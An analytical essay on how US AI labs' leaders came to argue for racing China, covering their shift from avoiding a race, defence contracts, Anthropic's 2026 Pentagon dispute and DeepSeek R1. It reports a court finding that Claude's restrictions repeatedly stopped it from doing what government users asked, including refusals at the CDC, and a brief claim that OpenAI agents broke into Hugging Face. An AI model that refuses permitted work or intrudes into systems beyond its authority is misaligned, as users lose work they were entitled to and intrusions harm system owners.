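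Holding back Claude was a sacrifice, because OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and took the market that Anthropic might have entered first. But the written commitment covered only what Anthropic published and how it showed off new capabilities, which is less than people often assume. It did not rule out building the most capable model in the world. A commenter in *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety*, an online discussion of the essay, recalled an unnamed employee going further and saying that the company wanted to stay near the front but not lead, so as not to speed up the race. This account is second-hand, and the same commenter thought that Claude had been ahead of the public competition when it came out.

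Anthropic said it worked near the frontier because some dangers might appear only in systems close to human ability, and some safety techniques work only on large models. It also argued that if large models turned out to be very dangerous, somebody would need to study them to prove it. Anthropic acknowledged a "difficult trade-off", because safety research on powerful models could speed up the arrival of dangerous ones. It planned to commit publicly to developing models beyond a certain capability only if it could meet safety standards.

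None of these reasons depends on China, but they require Anthropic to keep pace with the leading lab. This gave the company an argument for moving faster whenever its competitors did, whether they were American or Chinese.

Altman made the most direct appeal to China that summer. On 10 June 2023 he spoke by video link to a conference run by the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a nonprofit supported by China's science ministry and the city government. He said that "China has some of the best AI talent in the world" and that solving alignment, or getting AI systems to do what people intend, "requires the best minds from around the world". The academy was also a competitor of OpenAI, and Bloomberg News' *OpenAI's CEO Calls on China to Help Shape AI Safety Guidelines* (2023) noted that the president of Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had named it one of the three leaders in AI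 innovation.

The American companies Anthropic and Nvidia also sent speakers, according to ETCentric's *Altman Calls on China to Participate in Global AI Rulemaking*, and Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, took part. Altman gave his speech during a tour of 25 cities. Afterwards, OpenAI reported in *Insights from global conversations* (2023) that the policymakers it had met supported exploring a global framework for powerful future systems.

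OpenAI risked very little by making the appeal. ChatGPT wasn't available in China, so the company had no Chinese sales to lose, and Altman did not offer to share a model or delay one. A few weeks earlier, in London, he had said that OpenAI might leave the European Union if it passed AI rules then under discussion. He was more comfortable with the idea of global rules than with regional ones that were close to a vote. Still, it was not easy for an American chief executive to tell a Chinese audience that their researchers were needed while Washington was cutting off their supply of advanced chips.

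### What Altman told officials in 2017

Six years earlier, Altman had described China quite differently in private. He told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars to keep up, according to an investigation by Marantz and Ronan Farrow that The New Yorker published in April 2026. When the officials asked for evidence, he replied, "I've heard things." He repeated the claim in several meetings in and after the summer of 2017. After one of them, he told an official that he would follow up with evidence, but he never did, according to the passages of the investigation that Mowshowitz quotes.

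The officials investigated and found no sign that the project existed, according to the summary of the report in *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government* (Kanchwala, 2026). Altman told the New Yorker that he did not recall describing Beijing's efforts in exactly that way. Mowshowitz thinks the claim was false however Altman worded it.

China did publish its national AI plan that July, so Altman may have been exaggerating something real. But a public plan is very different from a secret crash programme to build AGI, and that difference made the request for billions seem urgent. Intelligence agencies can miss things, so their failure to find the project doesn't prove that there was none, but Altman was asking for public money and had no evidence to show them.

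The New Yorker also reported that executives in OpenAI's early years discussed a "countries plan". Page Hedley, a policy adviser, had suggested partnerships between AI labs to prevent an arms race. Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI and now its president, reportedly proposed the opposite: OpenAI could make money by playing world powers, including China and Russia, against one another, perhaps in a bidding war. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, said the aim was to create "a prisoner's dilemma, where all of the nations need to give us funding". Each government would pay because it feared what the others might get, even though all of them would be better off if everyone held back.

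The New Yorker reported that executives raised the idea with at least one possible donor and dropped it after several employees talked about quitting. OpenAI called this description "ridiculous". It said that people had at most "batted around" ideas about frameworks "to encourage cooperation between nations", according to PC Gamer's *OpenAI reportedly kicked around an 'insane' plan to pit world leaders against each other*. Brockman says he wasn't serious. In the WNYC Studios interview, Marantz added that the company had also defended itself by saying it had talked about giving the technology to other countries, not selling it.

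Some of the people who described the plan have reasons to think badly of OpenAI. Clark, for example, is now head of policy at Anthropic, its closest rival. But the New Yorker says it also relied on documents from the time, and OpenAI accepts that it discussed some arrangement involving several nations. The dispute is over what the arrangement was for and how seriously anyone took it. Hedley believed that the risk of losing staff mattered more to Altman than the risk of a war between great powers. If so, OpenAI's safety promises had an effect, since employees who had joined because of them were prepared to leave.

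The two episodes are hard to reconcile with a settled fear of China. Someone who believed in 2017 that Beijing was close to a weapon-like technology would not want OpenAI's leaders to consider letting China bid for it. The episodes fit better with a company that needed a lot of money and was trying out reasons for governments to provide it. However, they involve different people. Altman made the claim to the officials, and former colleagues name Brockman as the source of the countries plan.

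Altman made this claim the year before OpenAI published its Charter and about seven years before the leaders of American labs began to argue publicly, in 2024 essays, that the United States had to stay ahead of China. For OpenAI, at least, later Chinese progress can explain why the argument became public and more persuasive, but not where it came from. There is no comparable record of Anthropic's founders making the argument in private before 2023.

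## From avoiding a race to leading it: lab leaders' statements in 2024 and early 2025

Government advisers in Washington made a version of the China argument before the labs made theirs in public. In March 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised Congress and the White House, warned that China had the "might, talent, and ambition" to overtake the United States in AI within a decade. Former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt chaired the commission, and its 15 members included executives from Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon, according to Axios' *China will dominate AI unless U.S. invests more, commission warns* (2021).

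The commissioners asked for $40 billion as a "modest down payment" on federal AI spending that they expected to reach hundreds of billions, according to VentureBeat's *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence issues report*. Transformer adds that they wanted the Pentagon to spend five times as much on AI and work more closely with commercial suppliers, and that they wanted tighter controls on exports of chipmaking equipment. Some commissioners came from Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon, which all sell computing to the government, so they were recommending that their own customer spend more.

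Still, the commission's position was milder than those that followed. It held that the United States could compete "without ending collaborative AI research", according to the South China Morning Post's *US must face artificial intelligence competition from China*. The commission's argument did not depend on AGI arriving soon, whereas the essays of 2024 set a deadline for the contest.

### Aschenbrenner's warning

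Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems smarter than people. OpenAI fired him in April 2024 after he raised security concerns, according to Aalborg University. In June he published *Situational Awareness*, a book-length series of essays predicting AGI as early as 2027. Kannegieter (2024) objected that the forecast's assumptions needed more scrutiny.

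Aschenbrenner thought China was behind the United States but could catch up once the Communist Party "wakes up to AGI". In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he put China's best models on a par with those of second-tier American labs, and noted that one of the Chinese models had largely copied the design of Meta's Llama 2. But the Chinese chipmaker SMIC could already produce chips of the same generation as Nvidia's A100, and Huawei's AI chip, made with that process, cost only two to three times as much as Nvidia's for the same performance. In a decade China had also added roughly as much electricity capacity as the United States had in total. He thought spies could get China whatever else it needed, because he considered security at American labs so poor that infiltrating them would be trivial.

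All this is evidence of what China could do. Aschenbrenner wrote that he did not know the Party's intentions, but he expected it to start racing as AI revenues and data centres grew. That may be a sensible assumption for a military planner, but it is hard to test, because it could be true even if China showed no interest in AGI at any given moment.

He wanted American labs to secure their research within one to two years, build their computing clusters in the United States instead of in "dictatorships that offer easy money", and work with the military and intelligence agencies. Soon after publishing, he launched a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy companies, chips and data centres. Transformer reported in 2026 that it managed over $1.5 billion. The fund gives him a stake in the build-out he predicted, but the security measures he wanted would have cost the labs money and slowed their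 work.

### Altman and Amodei

On 25 July 2024 Altman argued in the Washington Post that AI would be led either by the United States and its allies or by authoritarian governments, and wrote that "there is no third option". Thirteen months earlier he had told an audience in Beijing that alignment needed the best minds from around the world. According to *Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure ‘democratic AI’* (Ma, 2024), Altman warned that authoritarian governments, if they took the lead, would force companies to hand over users' data and would develop new cyberweapons. As evidence he cited two statements from 2017, China's goal of leading the world in AI by 2030 and Vladimir Putin's remark that the winner in AI would "become the ruler of the world", which show ambition rather than progress.

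Altman made four requests, which Axios' *Altman urges U.S. action to beat China in AI race* (2024) quoted at length. He wanted government and industry to develop better defences against model theft and to build far more data centres and power plants. He also asked for "clarity" about export controls and foreign investment rules, and for new international institutions, perhaps modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. The last request retained part of his earlier appeal for global rules. Better security would directly protect an American lead. The data centres might too, but OpenAI needed them whether or not China was close behind. GZERO Media's *What Sam Altman wants from Washington* also detected an undertone that the government should trust the industry to regulate itself.

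Amodei's essay "Machines of Loving Grace" followed in October. Much of it is about curing disease and reducing poverty, but it also sets out an "entente strategy", which he credited to a draft from the RAND Corporation, a think tank. A coalition of democracies would seek a clear lead by protecting its own supply of components, "scaling quickly", and cutting off or slowing its rivals' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. It would then use AI to gain military superiority, while offering a share of the benefits to countries that supported its efforts to promote democracy. As more countries joined, its opponents would become isolated and eventually find it better to accept the offer than to fight. Amodei hoped this might lead to an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the moment the Soviet Union fell.

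His reason was that "AI-powered authoritarianism seems too terrible to contemplate" (quoted in North, 2025, *Some extracts from Dario Amodei's 2024 essay*). This argument is about how authoritarian governments would use powerful AI, and it does not establish how close China was to building it. Amodei's emphasis had also changed since 2022, when Anthropic held back its first Claude model partly because it was not sure it wanted to "kick off a race", as he later recalled in CFR's *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*. By 2024 he was recommending that democracies scale quickly.

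On 6 January 2025, Amodei and Matt Pottinger, deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, took the case to the incoming Trump administration in the Wall Street Journal. *Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage* (Amodei and Pottinger, 2025) predicted that by 2027 AI would probably be smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most fields of science and engineering, and able to design new weapons. Its subheading said that China was trying to catch up and called for "proactive development efforts and strong export controls".

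DeepSeek released its R1 model two weeks later, so R1 cannot have prompted the article, although Amodei soon cited R1 in another essay, "On DeepSeek and Export Controls". He told ChinaTalk that Anthropic had been following DeepSeek for more than a year. He also said he had long believed that the United States must stay ahead, but that "this is just the first time I'm talking about it". He had already set out this view in two essays and the Wall Street Journal article, so that wasn't quite right, but the interview gave his fullest explanation of how it fitted with his worries about safety.

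Amodei argued that trying to stay ahead of China by going faster leaves less time to be careful, while holding China back with export controls creates more. With a two-year lead, the United States might spend six months making its own systems safe. He agreed that China would jump ahead if America slowed down, calling this objection to AI safety laws "absolutely correct." He therefore saw chip controls as a way to make room for safety rules, though he warned that the plan might be futile.

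Aschenbrenner also wanted a lead large enough to leave time for safety work, and he too thought two years would be healthy. But he expected electricity and construction, not chips, to limit the largest training clusters, and thought China's existing chip technology was good enough. Amodei expected Chinese chips to remain well behind throughout the period that mattered, which he put at 2026 to 2030. If Aschenbrenner was right, export controls would delay China less than Amodei hoped, and protecting the labs from theft would matter more. Aschenbrenner still praised the controls, but he expected less from them than Amodei did.

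Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, also expected powerful AI soon. *Against racing to AGI* quotes him as saying that human-level AI was "probably three to five years away". He emphasized China less than Altman or Amodei did, but in February 2025 he co-signed the Google post stating that democracies should lead in AI.

Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reported that in July 2026 Zuckerberg presented widely available "personal superintelligence" as a safeguard against a different concentration of power, in the hands of a few companies and governments. His position fits poorly with a strategy of denying rivals the technology, because anything Meta makes available to everyone is also available in China.

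### From a better model to domination

Altman and Amodei mostly assumed that the leader in AI would gain great power over everyone else. Aschenbrenner tried to show how this would happen, and his account supplies the steps that Bauschard found missing.

The scenario begins with AI systems that can do AI research. They improve their successors, which do the research faster still, and within months or a few years the leading lab goes from roughly human-level systems to far superhuman ones. Researchers call this an intelligence explosion. The country that controls those systems then has the equivalent of billions of scientists and engineers. It sets them to work on weapons and makes decades of military progress in a few years. The results include software, such as hacking tools that can disable much of an enemy's forces, and machines, such as swarms of autonomous drones, which robot factories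 produce in enormous numbers.

Nuclear weapons would normally deter a country from using such an advantage, but Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence would probably overcome that deterrent. In his account, better sensors would find submarines and mobile launchers, mouse-sized drones would sabotage them, and missile defences would stop any remaining missiles.

Like Anthropic, Aschenbrenner expects AI to free dictators from their dependence on soldiers and police. He adds that a ruler with an obedient robot army would no longer risk a coup or an uprising, so the dictatorship could last indefinitely. He believes the Chinese Communist Party could create such a dictatorship.

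His main historical evidence is the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but the American-led coalition, with technology 20 to 30 years ahead, defeated it in a 100-hour ground war. By his figures, the coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost at least 20,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. He suggests that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive.

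The comparison shows what an army can do with a large lead in weapons. The coalition had spent years building its weapons and training people to use them, so the war does not show how quickly a lead in models becomes a lead in weapons. Iraq also had no nuclear arms. Hacking is the most plausible early step because software does not need a factory. OpenAI's agents did break into Hugging Face in 2026, though a company's servers are not a military network. Disarming a nuclear power is much harder, since a single submarine that escapes detection could destroy several cities.

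### Whether the winner can dominate

In *Against racing to AGI*, the philosophers Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum question whether the first country to build AGI would gain a decisive strategic advantage. They imagine AI improving through numbered levels. The advantage might depend on the size of the lead, so that a country at level 30 could dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. Supporters of a race often assume instead that at some level the leader can dominate anyone even one level below.

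If so, the winner needs a wide lead and has to keep it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give several reasons to think this would be difficult. Advancing the frontier may cost more than catching up to it, especially when the follower can distil the leader's models. A rival can also steal the models. Observers generally put AI companies' security at level two or three on a five-level scale, where level five means resisting the most determined operations of powerful states. A government that expected to lose its independence might also sabotage or bomb the leader's data centres.

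The best reply from supporters of racing is that an intelligence explosion would turn a short lead in time into a large gap in capability. If AI advances ten levels in six months, a country six months behind is ten levels behind. Aschenbrenner argues this when he writes that a lead of "mere months" could be decisive. He would answer the point about theft by securing the labs, which is why security is his first demand.

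Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum respond that an intelligence explosion also makes people more likely to lose control of the technology, in which case nobody gains the advantage. This is a good argument against a government that races to dominate others, but a weaker one against a government that fears being dominated. Even a modest chance that Beijing could win and stay in control would give the fearful government a reason to want to be ahead.

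Supporters of racing have a harder time answering the threat of sabotage. Aschenbrenner himself expects the incentives for first strikes to be "tremendous". He proposes offering China a deal once it is clear that the United States will win. The United States would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and to share the peaceful benefits. But China would have the strongest reason to attack at that point, because it would have to trust a promise from a country that might soon be able to disarm it.

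Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum summarise the disagreement with a simple game between two countries. The numbers show how good each outcome is for one of them, and only their order matters:

| Own choice | Rival's choice | Value on the racing view | Value after their objections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold back | Holds back | 3 | 3 |
| Race | Holds back | 4 | 3 |
| Hold back | Races | 0 | 0 |
| Race | Races | 2 | 1 |

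On the racing view, a country does better by racing whatever its rival does, even though both would prefer that neither raced. The two philosophers assign lower values to racing alone, because winning may not bring domination, and to a mutual race, because it adds a risk of catastrophe. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. That is strictly true, but with their numbers racing is never worse than holding back, and it is better if the rival races. A country that thought China might race would therefore still have a reason to race.

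Their case therefore also depends on the claim that a country's choice affects its rival's. If American racing persuades Beijing that it has to race too, racing makes the worst shared outcome more likely. They argue that no AGI race was under way when they wrote, pointing to low government investment, the movement of researchers between countries and the release of open-weight models. They also propose ways to keep a rival from starting one, including verified agreements and threats to disrupt any project that goes too far. Aschenbrenner considers a lead valuable because he thinks a few months could decide everything, and he considers a treaty unstable because those stakes would tempt each side to cheat.

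Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, would change the numbers further. *The Hopium Wars*, his reply to Amodei's entente strategy, describes the contest as a "suicide race" that both countries lose if either finishes. He argued that people are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it. If he is right, a country gains nothing by racing, whether or not its rival races. Tegmark would have each country set safety standards in its own interest, allow AI tools that meet them, and keep AGI off the market until someone can show that it can be controlled. Amodei and Aschenbrenner accept that losing control is possible, but they expect to avoid it. The choice between their strategy and Tegmark's depends largely on how likely loss of control is compared with a lasting dictatorship, and nobody had a reliable estimate of either.

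### Why the leaders changed their public position

One explanation for the turn is that AGI came to seem near. A contest that looked distant in 2018 looked urgent by 2024, so people who had always feared an authoritarian lead began to say so. If this is right, the leaders who made the argument would have expected AGI soon and asked for measures that would take effect within a few years, including inconvenient ones.

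Amodei fits this pattern fairly well. He told CFR he was 70 to 80% confident that AI would reach the level of Nobel Prize winners within about two to four years, and he told ChinaTalk that the prospect of China catching up in chips over 10 to 15 years was "almost irrelevant". Aschenbrenner's urgent demands for security fit too. Hassabis had a similar forecast but put less weight on China, so believing that AGI is near does not by itself lead someone to make the argument about China.

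The other explanation is that the labs needed more money, power and official goodwill than they could get by promising to be careful. If so, their leaders should make the argument when those things are on offer, ask for what suits their business plans, and change their emphasis when the government changes. Altman's record fits this better. In 2017 he cited a Chinese AGI project when asking for public money, and nearness could not explain that request. On 6 November 2024, just after Trump's election victory, he posted that it was "critically important" for the United States to keep its lead. Within a month he said Trump would be "very good" at building the infrastructure AI needed (Pringle, 2024, *Sam Altman backs Donald Trump to help America defeat China*). But he had already asked for the same infrastructure in July, when he told Axios that OpenAI would work with whoever became president.

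Amodei's support for export controls is a less useful test of his motives, because the controls would both preserve an American lead and weaken Anthropic's Chinese competitors. His persistence after the government changed course is more informative. The Trump administration moved towards selling American technology as widely as possible, but in July 2026 Amodei was still asking for tighter controls on chips, Axios reported. A wish to win the White House's favour can't easily explain that, although a wish to hold back competitors still can.

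## Defence work, 2024–2026

Working for the armed forces, unlike asking for export controls, required the labs to change their own rules. OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and Google all had rules that limited such work, and each loosened them between January 2024 and February 2025.

The AI labs were late to a growing defence market. The Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, according to Transformer. Defence contractors had been citing China for years. Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, which prepares training data, told a House subcommittee that victory goes to the country that can "most rapidly and effectively integrate new technology into war-fighting". Scale won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022, and Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion.

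### Project Maven

The Pentagon set up Project Maven in 2017 because its analysts could not keep up with the footage its drones recorded. Google supplied software that picked out objects such as vehicles for people to examine. Employees objected that the software, though it did not fire weapons, would help the military choose whom to strike. Thousands signed a letter to Sundar Pichai that said Google "should not be in the business of war", and some resigned. In June 2018 Google announced that it would not renew the contract, and days later it published the AI principles it kept until 2025.

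Maven continued without Google, and Palantir became one of its main suppliers. The protest therefore changed Google's work more than the Pentagon's capabilities. Google's principles also allowed other military work. In December 2022, Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle won shares of a Pentagon cloud computing contract worth up to $9 billion.

### Four companies change their rules

| Company and date | Earlier rule | New rule |
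|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 10 January 2024 | No "weapons development" and no "military and warfare" uses | No use of the service to harm people, with developing or using weapons as an example |
| Meta, 4 November 2024 | No military or warfare uses of Llama | An exception for US defence and security agencies and their contractors |
| Anthropic, June and November 2024 | One usage policy for all customers | Exceptions for selected agencies, then access to Claude on classified networks through Palantir and Amazon |
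| Google, 4 February 2025 | No weapons, and no surveillance that violates international norms | Human oversight and respect for international law, with no list of excluded uses |

OpenAI did not mention China when it explained why it had removed its ban on military uses, a change The Intercept (2024) reported two days after it took effect. A spokesperson said the company was already working with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on tools to secure open-source software. According to the statement in Verdict, it "was not clear" whether the old ban allowed this work. That would better explain an exception for cyber defence than the removal of the whole ban. The Decoder reported that the spokesperson would not comment on whether the new policy's rule against harming others generally excluded military use. Palazzolo, in *ChatGPT Coming To an Army Near You*, suggested a commercial reason for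 the change: the narrower rule could open a lucrative defence market to OpenAI.

Anthropic's announcement with Palantir and Amazon emphasised how quickly Claude could help officials work through large amounts of data. It didn't rely on China either, though the entente strategy Amodei had published a month earlier gave the company a China argument. In June 2024, when Anthropic first let selected agencies use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence, it kept its ban on malicious cyber operations, but by January 2026 its terms for Pentagon work permitted offensive cyber operations.

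On 1 November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the People's Liberation Army had used an early version of Meta's Llama to build ChatBIT, a tool for gathering and processing military intelligence. Meta replied that its terms forbade this use, and that one outdated American model was irrelevant when China was investing more than a trillion dollars in AI. Three days after the report, Meta opened Llama to American defence agencies and to companies such as Lockheed Martin and Anduril. It argued that the United States needed its own open models to succeed because China was racing to develop competing ones.

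The timing suggests that Meta hurried its announcement because of the report, but it had probably been talking to so many contractors for longer than a weekend. Its best argument was that the ban on military use was unfair, because Meta could not enforce its terms in China and the ban had restrained only the armed forces that obeyed it. However, ChatBIT was weak evidence of a threat. Its developers had trained it on about 100,000 military dialogue records, a very small collection, and nobody showed that Chinese forces were using it. If the danger was real, it was also a reason not to release the next Llama to everyone, but Meta did not accept that argument.

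OpenAI first cited China to explain its defence work in December 2024, when it agreed to work with Anduril, which makes drones and other autonomous weapons, on systems that detect and respond to hostile drones. The announcement cited the AI race between the United States and China and warned that America could lose its technological edge. Eleven months earlier, OpenAI had removed the rule that would have prevented this work, and on the public record it did not give China as a reason for that change.

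Google's case falls in between, since its post appealed to democratic leadership in AI without naming China. That principle doesn't explain why the old list had to be dropped, because Google could have helped democracies lead while keeping its 2018 commitment not to build weapons.

### Ordinary software or AGI

The case for these deals did not depend on claims about Chinese AGI. The drones that OpenAI and Anduril set out to stop are dangerous because they are cheap and numerous, as the war in Ukraine had shown, and would be so even if China had never trained a language model. Intelligence analysts need help with documents regardless of which country has the best chatbot. ChatBIT was also an ordinary model, adapted for routine staff work.

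The narrower claim, that China's armed forces want to use today's kind of AI, has much better support. China's 2019 defence white paper predicted that war would become "intelligent", and Chinese military researchers publish papers on the subject. But this is only a reason for American forces to have good software and learn to use it, which was Wang's point to Congress about integrating new technology. It doesn't show that a few months' lead in models would decide a war, or that any particular lab has to be the supplier.

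Unlike the other arguments for defence work, Amodei's entente strategy depends on who builds the most powerful AI first, because it aims at military superiority through AI far more powerful than today's. Anthropic could have defended its work with Palantir without invoking this strategy.

### The 2025 contracts and the case for taking them

In June 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office gave OpenAI a contract worth up to $200 million. In July it made agreements with Anthropic, Google and Elon Musk's xAI, each with the same limit. The four companies could receive up to $800 million between them but had no guarantee of it. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) drew on records that Biddle's publication had sued to obtain, and some details became public only after that lawsuit.

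Supporters of defence work argue that democracies must be able to protect themselves. If that is right, an engineer who accepts this protection but refuses to help leaves soldiers with worse equipment and perhaps puts civilians in more danger from badly aimed weapons. Supporters add that elected officials should make decisions about the use of force because voters can remove a government but not a technology executive. They also argue that if a careful company refuses a contract, a less careful one may take it.

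The objections are mostly about how the technology is used after it is sold. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, noted that OpenAI dropped the words "military and warfare" while AI systems were being used to target civilians in Gaza, and called the remaining language vague. When OpenAI announced its work with Anduril, some employees questioned internally whether the company could limit the technology to defensive uses. About 200 Google DeepMind employees signed a letter in May 2024 asking the company to end its military contracts.

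OpenAI replied to its staff that the partnership covered only defence against drones. That limit sets the contract apart from others, but a system that identifies a flying object and recommends a response needs little change to be used in an attack. The argument about elected officials is stronger, though it works better against a company that wants to direct military operations than against one that declines to sell something. Employees who refuse to work on a weapon do not stop the government from buying it elsewhere, as happened with Maven.

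The claim that a careful supplier improves matters depends on whether it can keep its conditions when a customer objects, a situation Anthropic faced in 2026.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil, the military's internal AI portal. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon then required Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses", and Anthropic agreed to give up most of them but kept two, against mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

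On surveillance, Anthropic argued that AI enables surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so a promise to obey the law would not be enough. On weapons, it argued that Claude was not reliable enough for a task in which a mistake could kill people. The objection on weapons could lapse as models improve. In a public statement, Amodei accepted that fully autonomous weapons might one day be necessary for national defence, and said Anthropic had offered to help make them reliable.

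In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to put the "any lawful use" term into every contract for AI services. On 24 February he met Amodei, called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", and said other vendors had never raised them. He gave the company three days to accept the term. If it refused, he would either use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions or declare it a supply chain risk, a label Congress created to keep saboteurs out of military systems. Amodei replied publicly that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree.

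On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. He signed the formal designation on 3 March. The next morning Emil Michael, the under secretary who had led the negotiations, emailed Amodei that "we are very close here".

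Within hours of the ban, OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified work and accepted the "all lawful" standard. Altman said the contract also ruled out domestic mass surveillance and kept people responsible for the use of force, and that OpenAI would build its own technical safeguards. Amodei dismissed these as "safety theater" in a leaked message to staff. After criticism from outsiders and its own employees, OpenAI added more explicit wording on the surveillance of Americans. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led its robotics work, resigned over the deal.

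OpenAI and Anthropic wanted similar limits on paper, but they differed over who would decide what those limits meant. OpenAI relied heavily on existing law and Pentagon policy, which the government can interpret and partly rewrite, while Anthropic wanted restrictions that would hold even where the law permitted the use. If Anthropic was right that surveillance law was out of date, OpenAI's version offered less protection against harmful surveillance that the law still allowed.

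### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had used two statutes. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on 27 August. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a fair hearing. She wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier, but that the evidence did not support treating Anthropic as a saboteur. Once Anthropic has delivered a model to the military, it can't see the prompts, change the model or switch it off. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was likely to appeal.

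The D.C. Circuit ruled two to one for the Pentagon on 25 September. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* that the court found "ample support" for the view that Claude presented a security risk. The majority pointed out that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. It also held that the president and the secretary should decide "how best to balance the competing risks".

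The rulings rest partly on different fears. Lin's findings address the fear that Anthropic might disable Claude during a war. They address less fully the fear that Claude might refuse an order by itself, because a model trained to refuse keeps that training wherever it runs. The best-documented refusals, though, occurred at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Lin found that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. The Pentagon also tests each model on prompts that imitate real tasks before deploying it, so it has a chance to find refusals in advance. Lin noted that the government's record did not discuss why such tests would miss hidden biases or drift in the model's behaviour.

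The appeals court's decision leaves in force a label that bars the military and its contractors from using Claude. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse judged a rehearing likely (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). Meanwhile, the Pentagon has replaced Claude. ChatGPT and xAI's Grok joined Google's Gemini on the military portal on 31 August (Vincent, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, 2026). In September, officials expected to have all classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026).

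### National security on both sides

Both sides said they were defending the country. Michael told CBS News that the Pentagon had to prepare for what China was doing and would not give a company a written promise to hold back. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, argued that no supplier of critical AI should keep control over lawful military uses (Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*). The concern is serious, because a better model is of little use in a war with China if commanders can't be sure it will do what they ask.

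Former secretaries of the armed services supported Anthropic in court, as did OpenAI and Google employees writing in a personal capacity, according to the docket in Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Amodei's position was consistent with his view of China. He wanted democracies to lead because he thought autocracies would use AI against their own people, and helping an American government watch its citizens would weaken that reason.

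Even a company that strongly believes in the China argument can refuse its own country's military. The argument gives a reason to help a democracy stay ahead, but it doesn't determine the terms of that help. Anthropic's refusal is better evidence of sincerity than most of what the labs have said about China, because Anthropic told the courts it could lose billions of dollars. It shows that Anthropic meant what it said about surveillance and weapons, but not that it is right about China. The company also gained something, as Claude went to the top of Apple's American app chart the weekend after the ban.

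The government didn't treat the argument as binding either. On 14 April Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Mythos, Anthropic's newest model, would keep America ahead of China, and put the American lead at only three to six months (Miami Herald's *Bessent calls Anthropic's Mythos a breakthrough in China AI race*). Yet six weeks earlier Hegseth had tried to cut Anthropic off from every military contractor, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft, whose data centres Anthropic needs to train and run its models. If he had succeeded, he would have crippled one of the leading American labs over a dispute about two contract terms. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reported that in May the administration was still defending the designation in court while looking for ways to use Mythos against cyberattacks.

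Anthropic lost its bargaining power because of its American competitors. Hegseth could reject its conditions, as he told Amodei, because OpenAI, Google and xAI were ready to supply the same service. If all four labs had insisted on the same two limits, the Pentagon would have had to accept them, force the companies to comply, or do without the best models.

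## DeepSeek and after: what is known about Chinese capability and intentions, 2025–2026

On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model that nearly matched the best American one. Reasoning models write out long workings before they answer. DeepSeek trained R1 largely by trial and error on mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer could check, reinforcing the kinds of working that led to correct answers. OpenAI had released the first reasoning model, o1, four months earlier, but kept its method and the model's raw workings private, so DeepSeek had to figure out much of the method for itself.

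R1's low cost attracted even more attention. It rivalled o1 at a thirtieth of the cost, according to *Open-weight models* by the research group Epoch AI. DeepSeek had also reported that the final training run for V3, the model underlying R1, cost $5.6 million. That figure covered about 2.8 million hours of chip time at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, but not salaries or earlier experiments. Many people compared it with the billions of dollars American labs were raising, which had to cover those expenses too. On 27 January Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value, as investors feared that labs would need fewer of its chips.

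Opponents of export controls took R1 as proof that the controls had failed, or had even led Chinese engineers to use chips more efficiently. Dario Amodei drew the opposite conclusion in his essay on DeepSeek. He argued that training costs had been falling for years and that V3 was roughly on trend. Because labs spend what they save on larger models, he argued, the number of chips a country can get would matter more than before.

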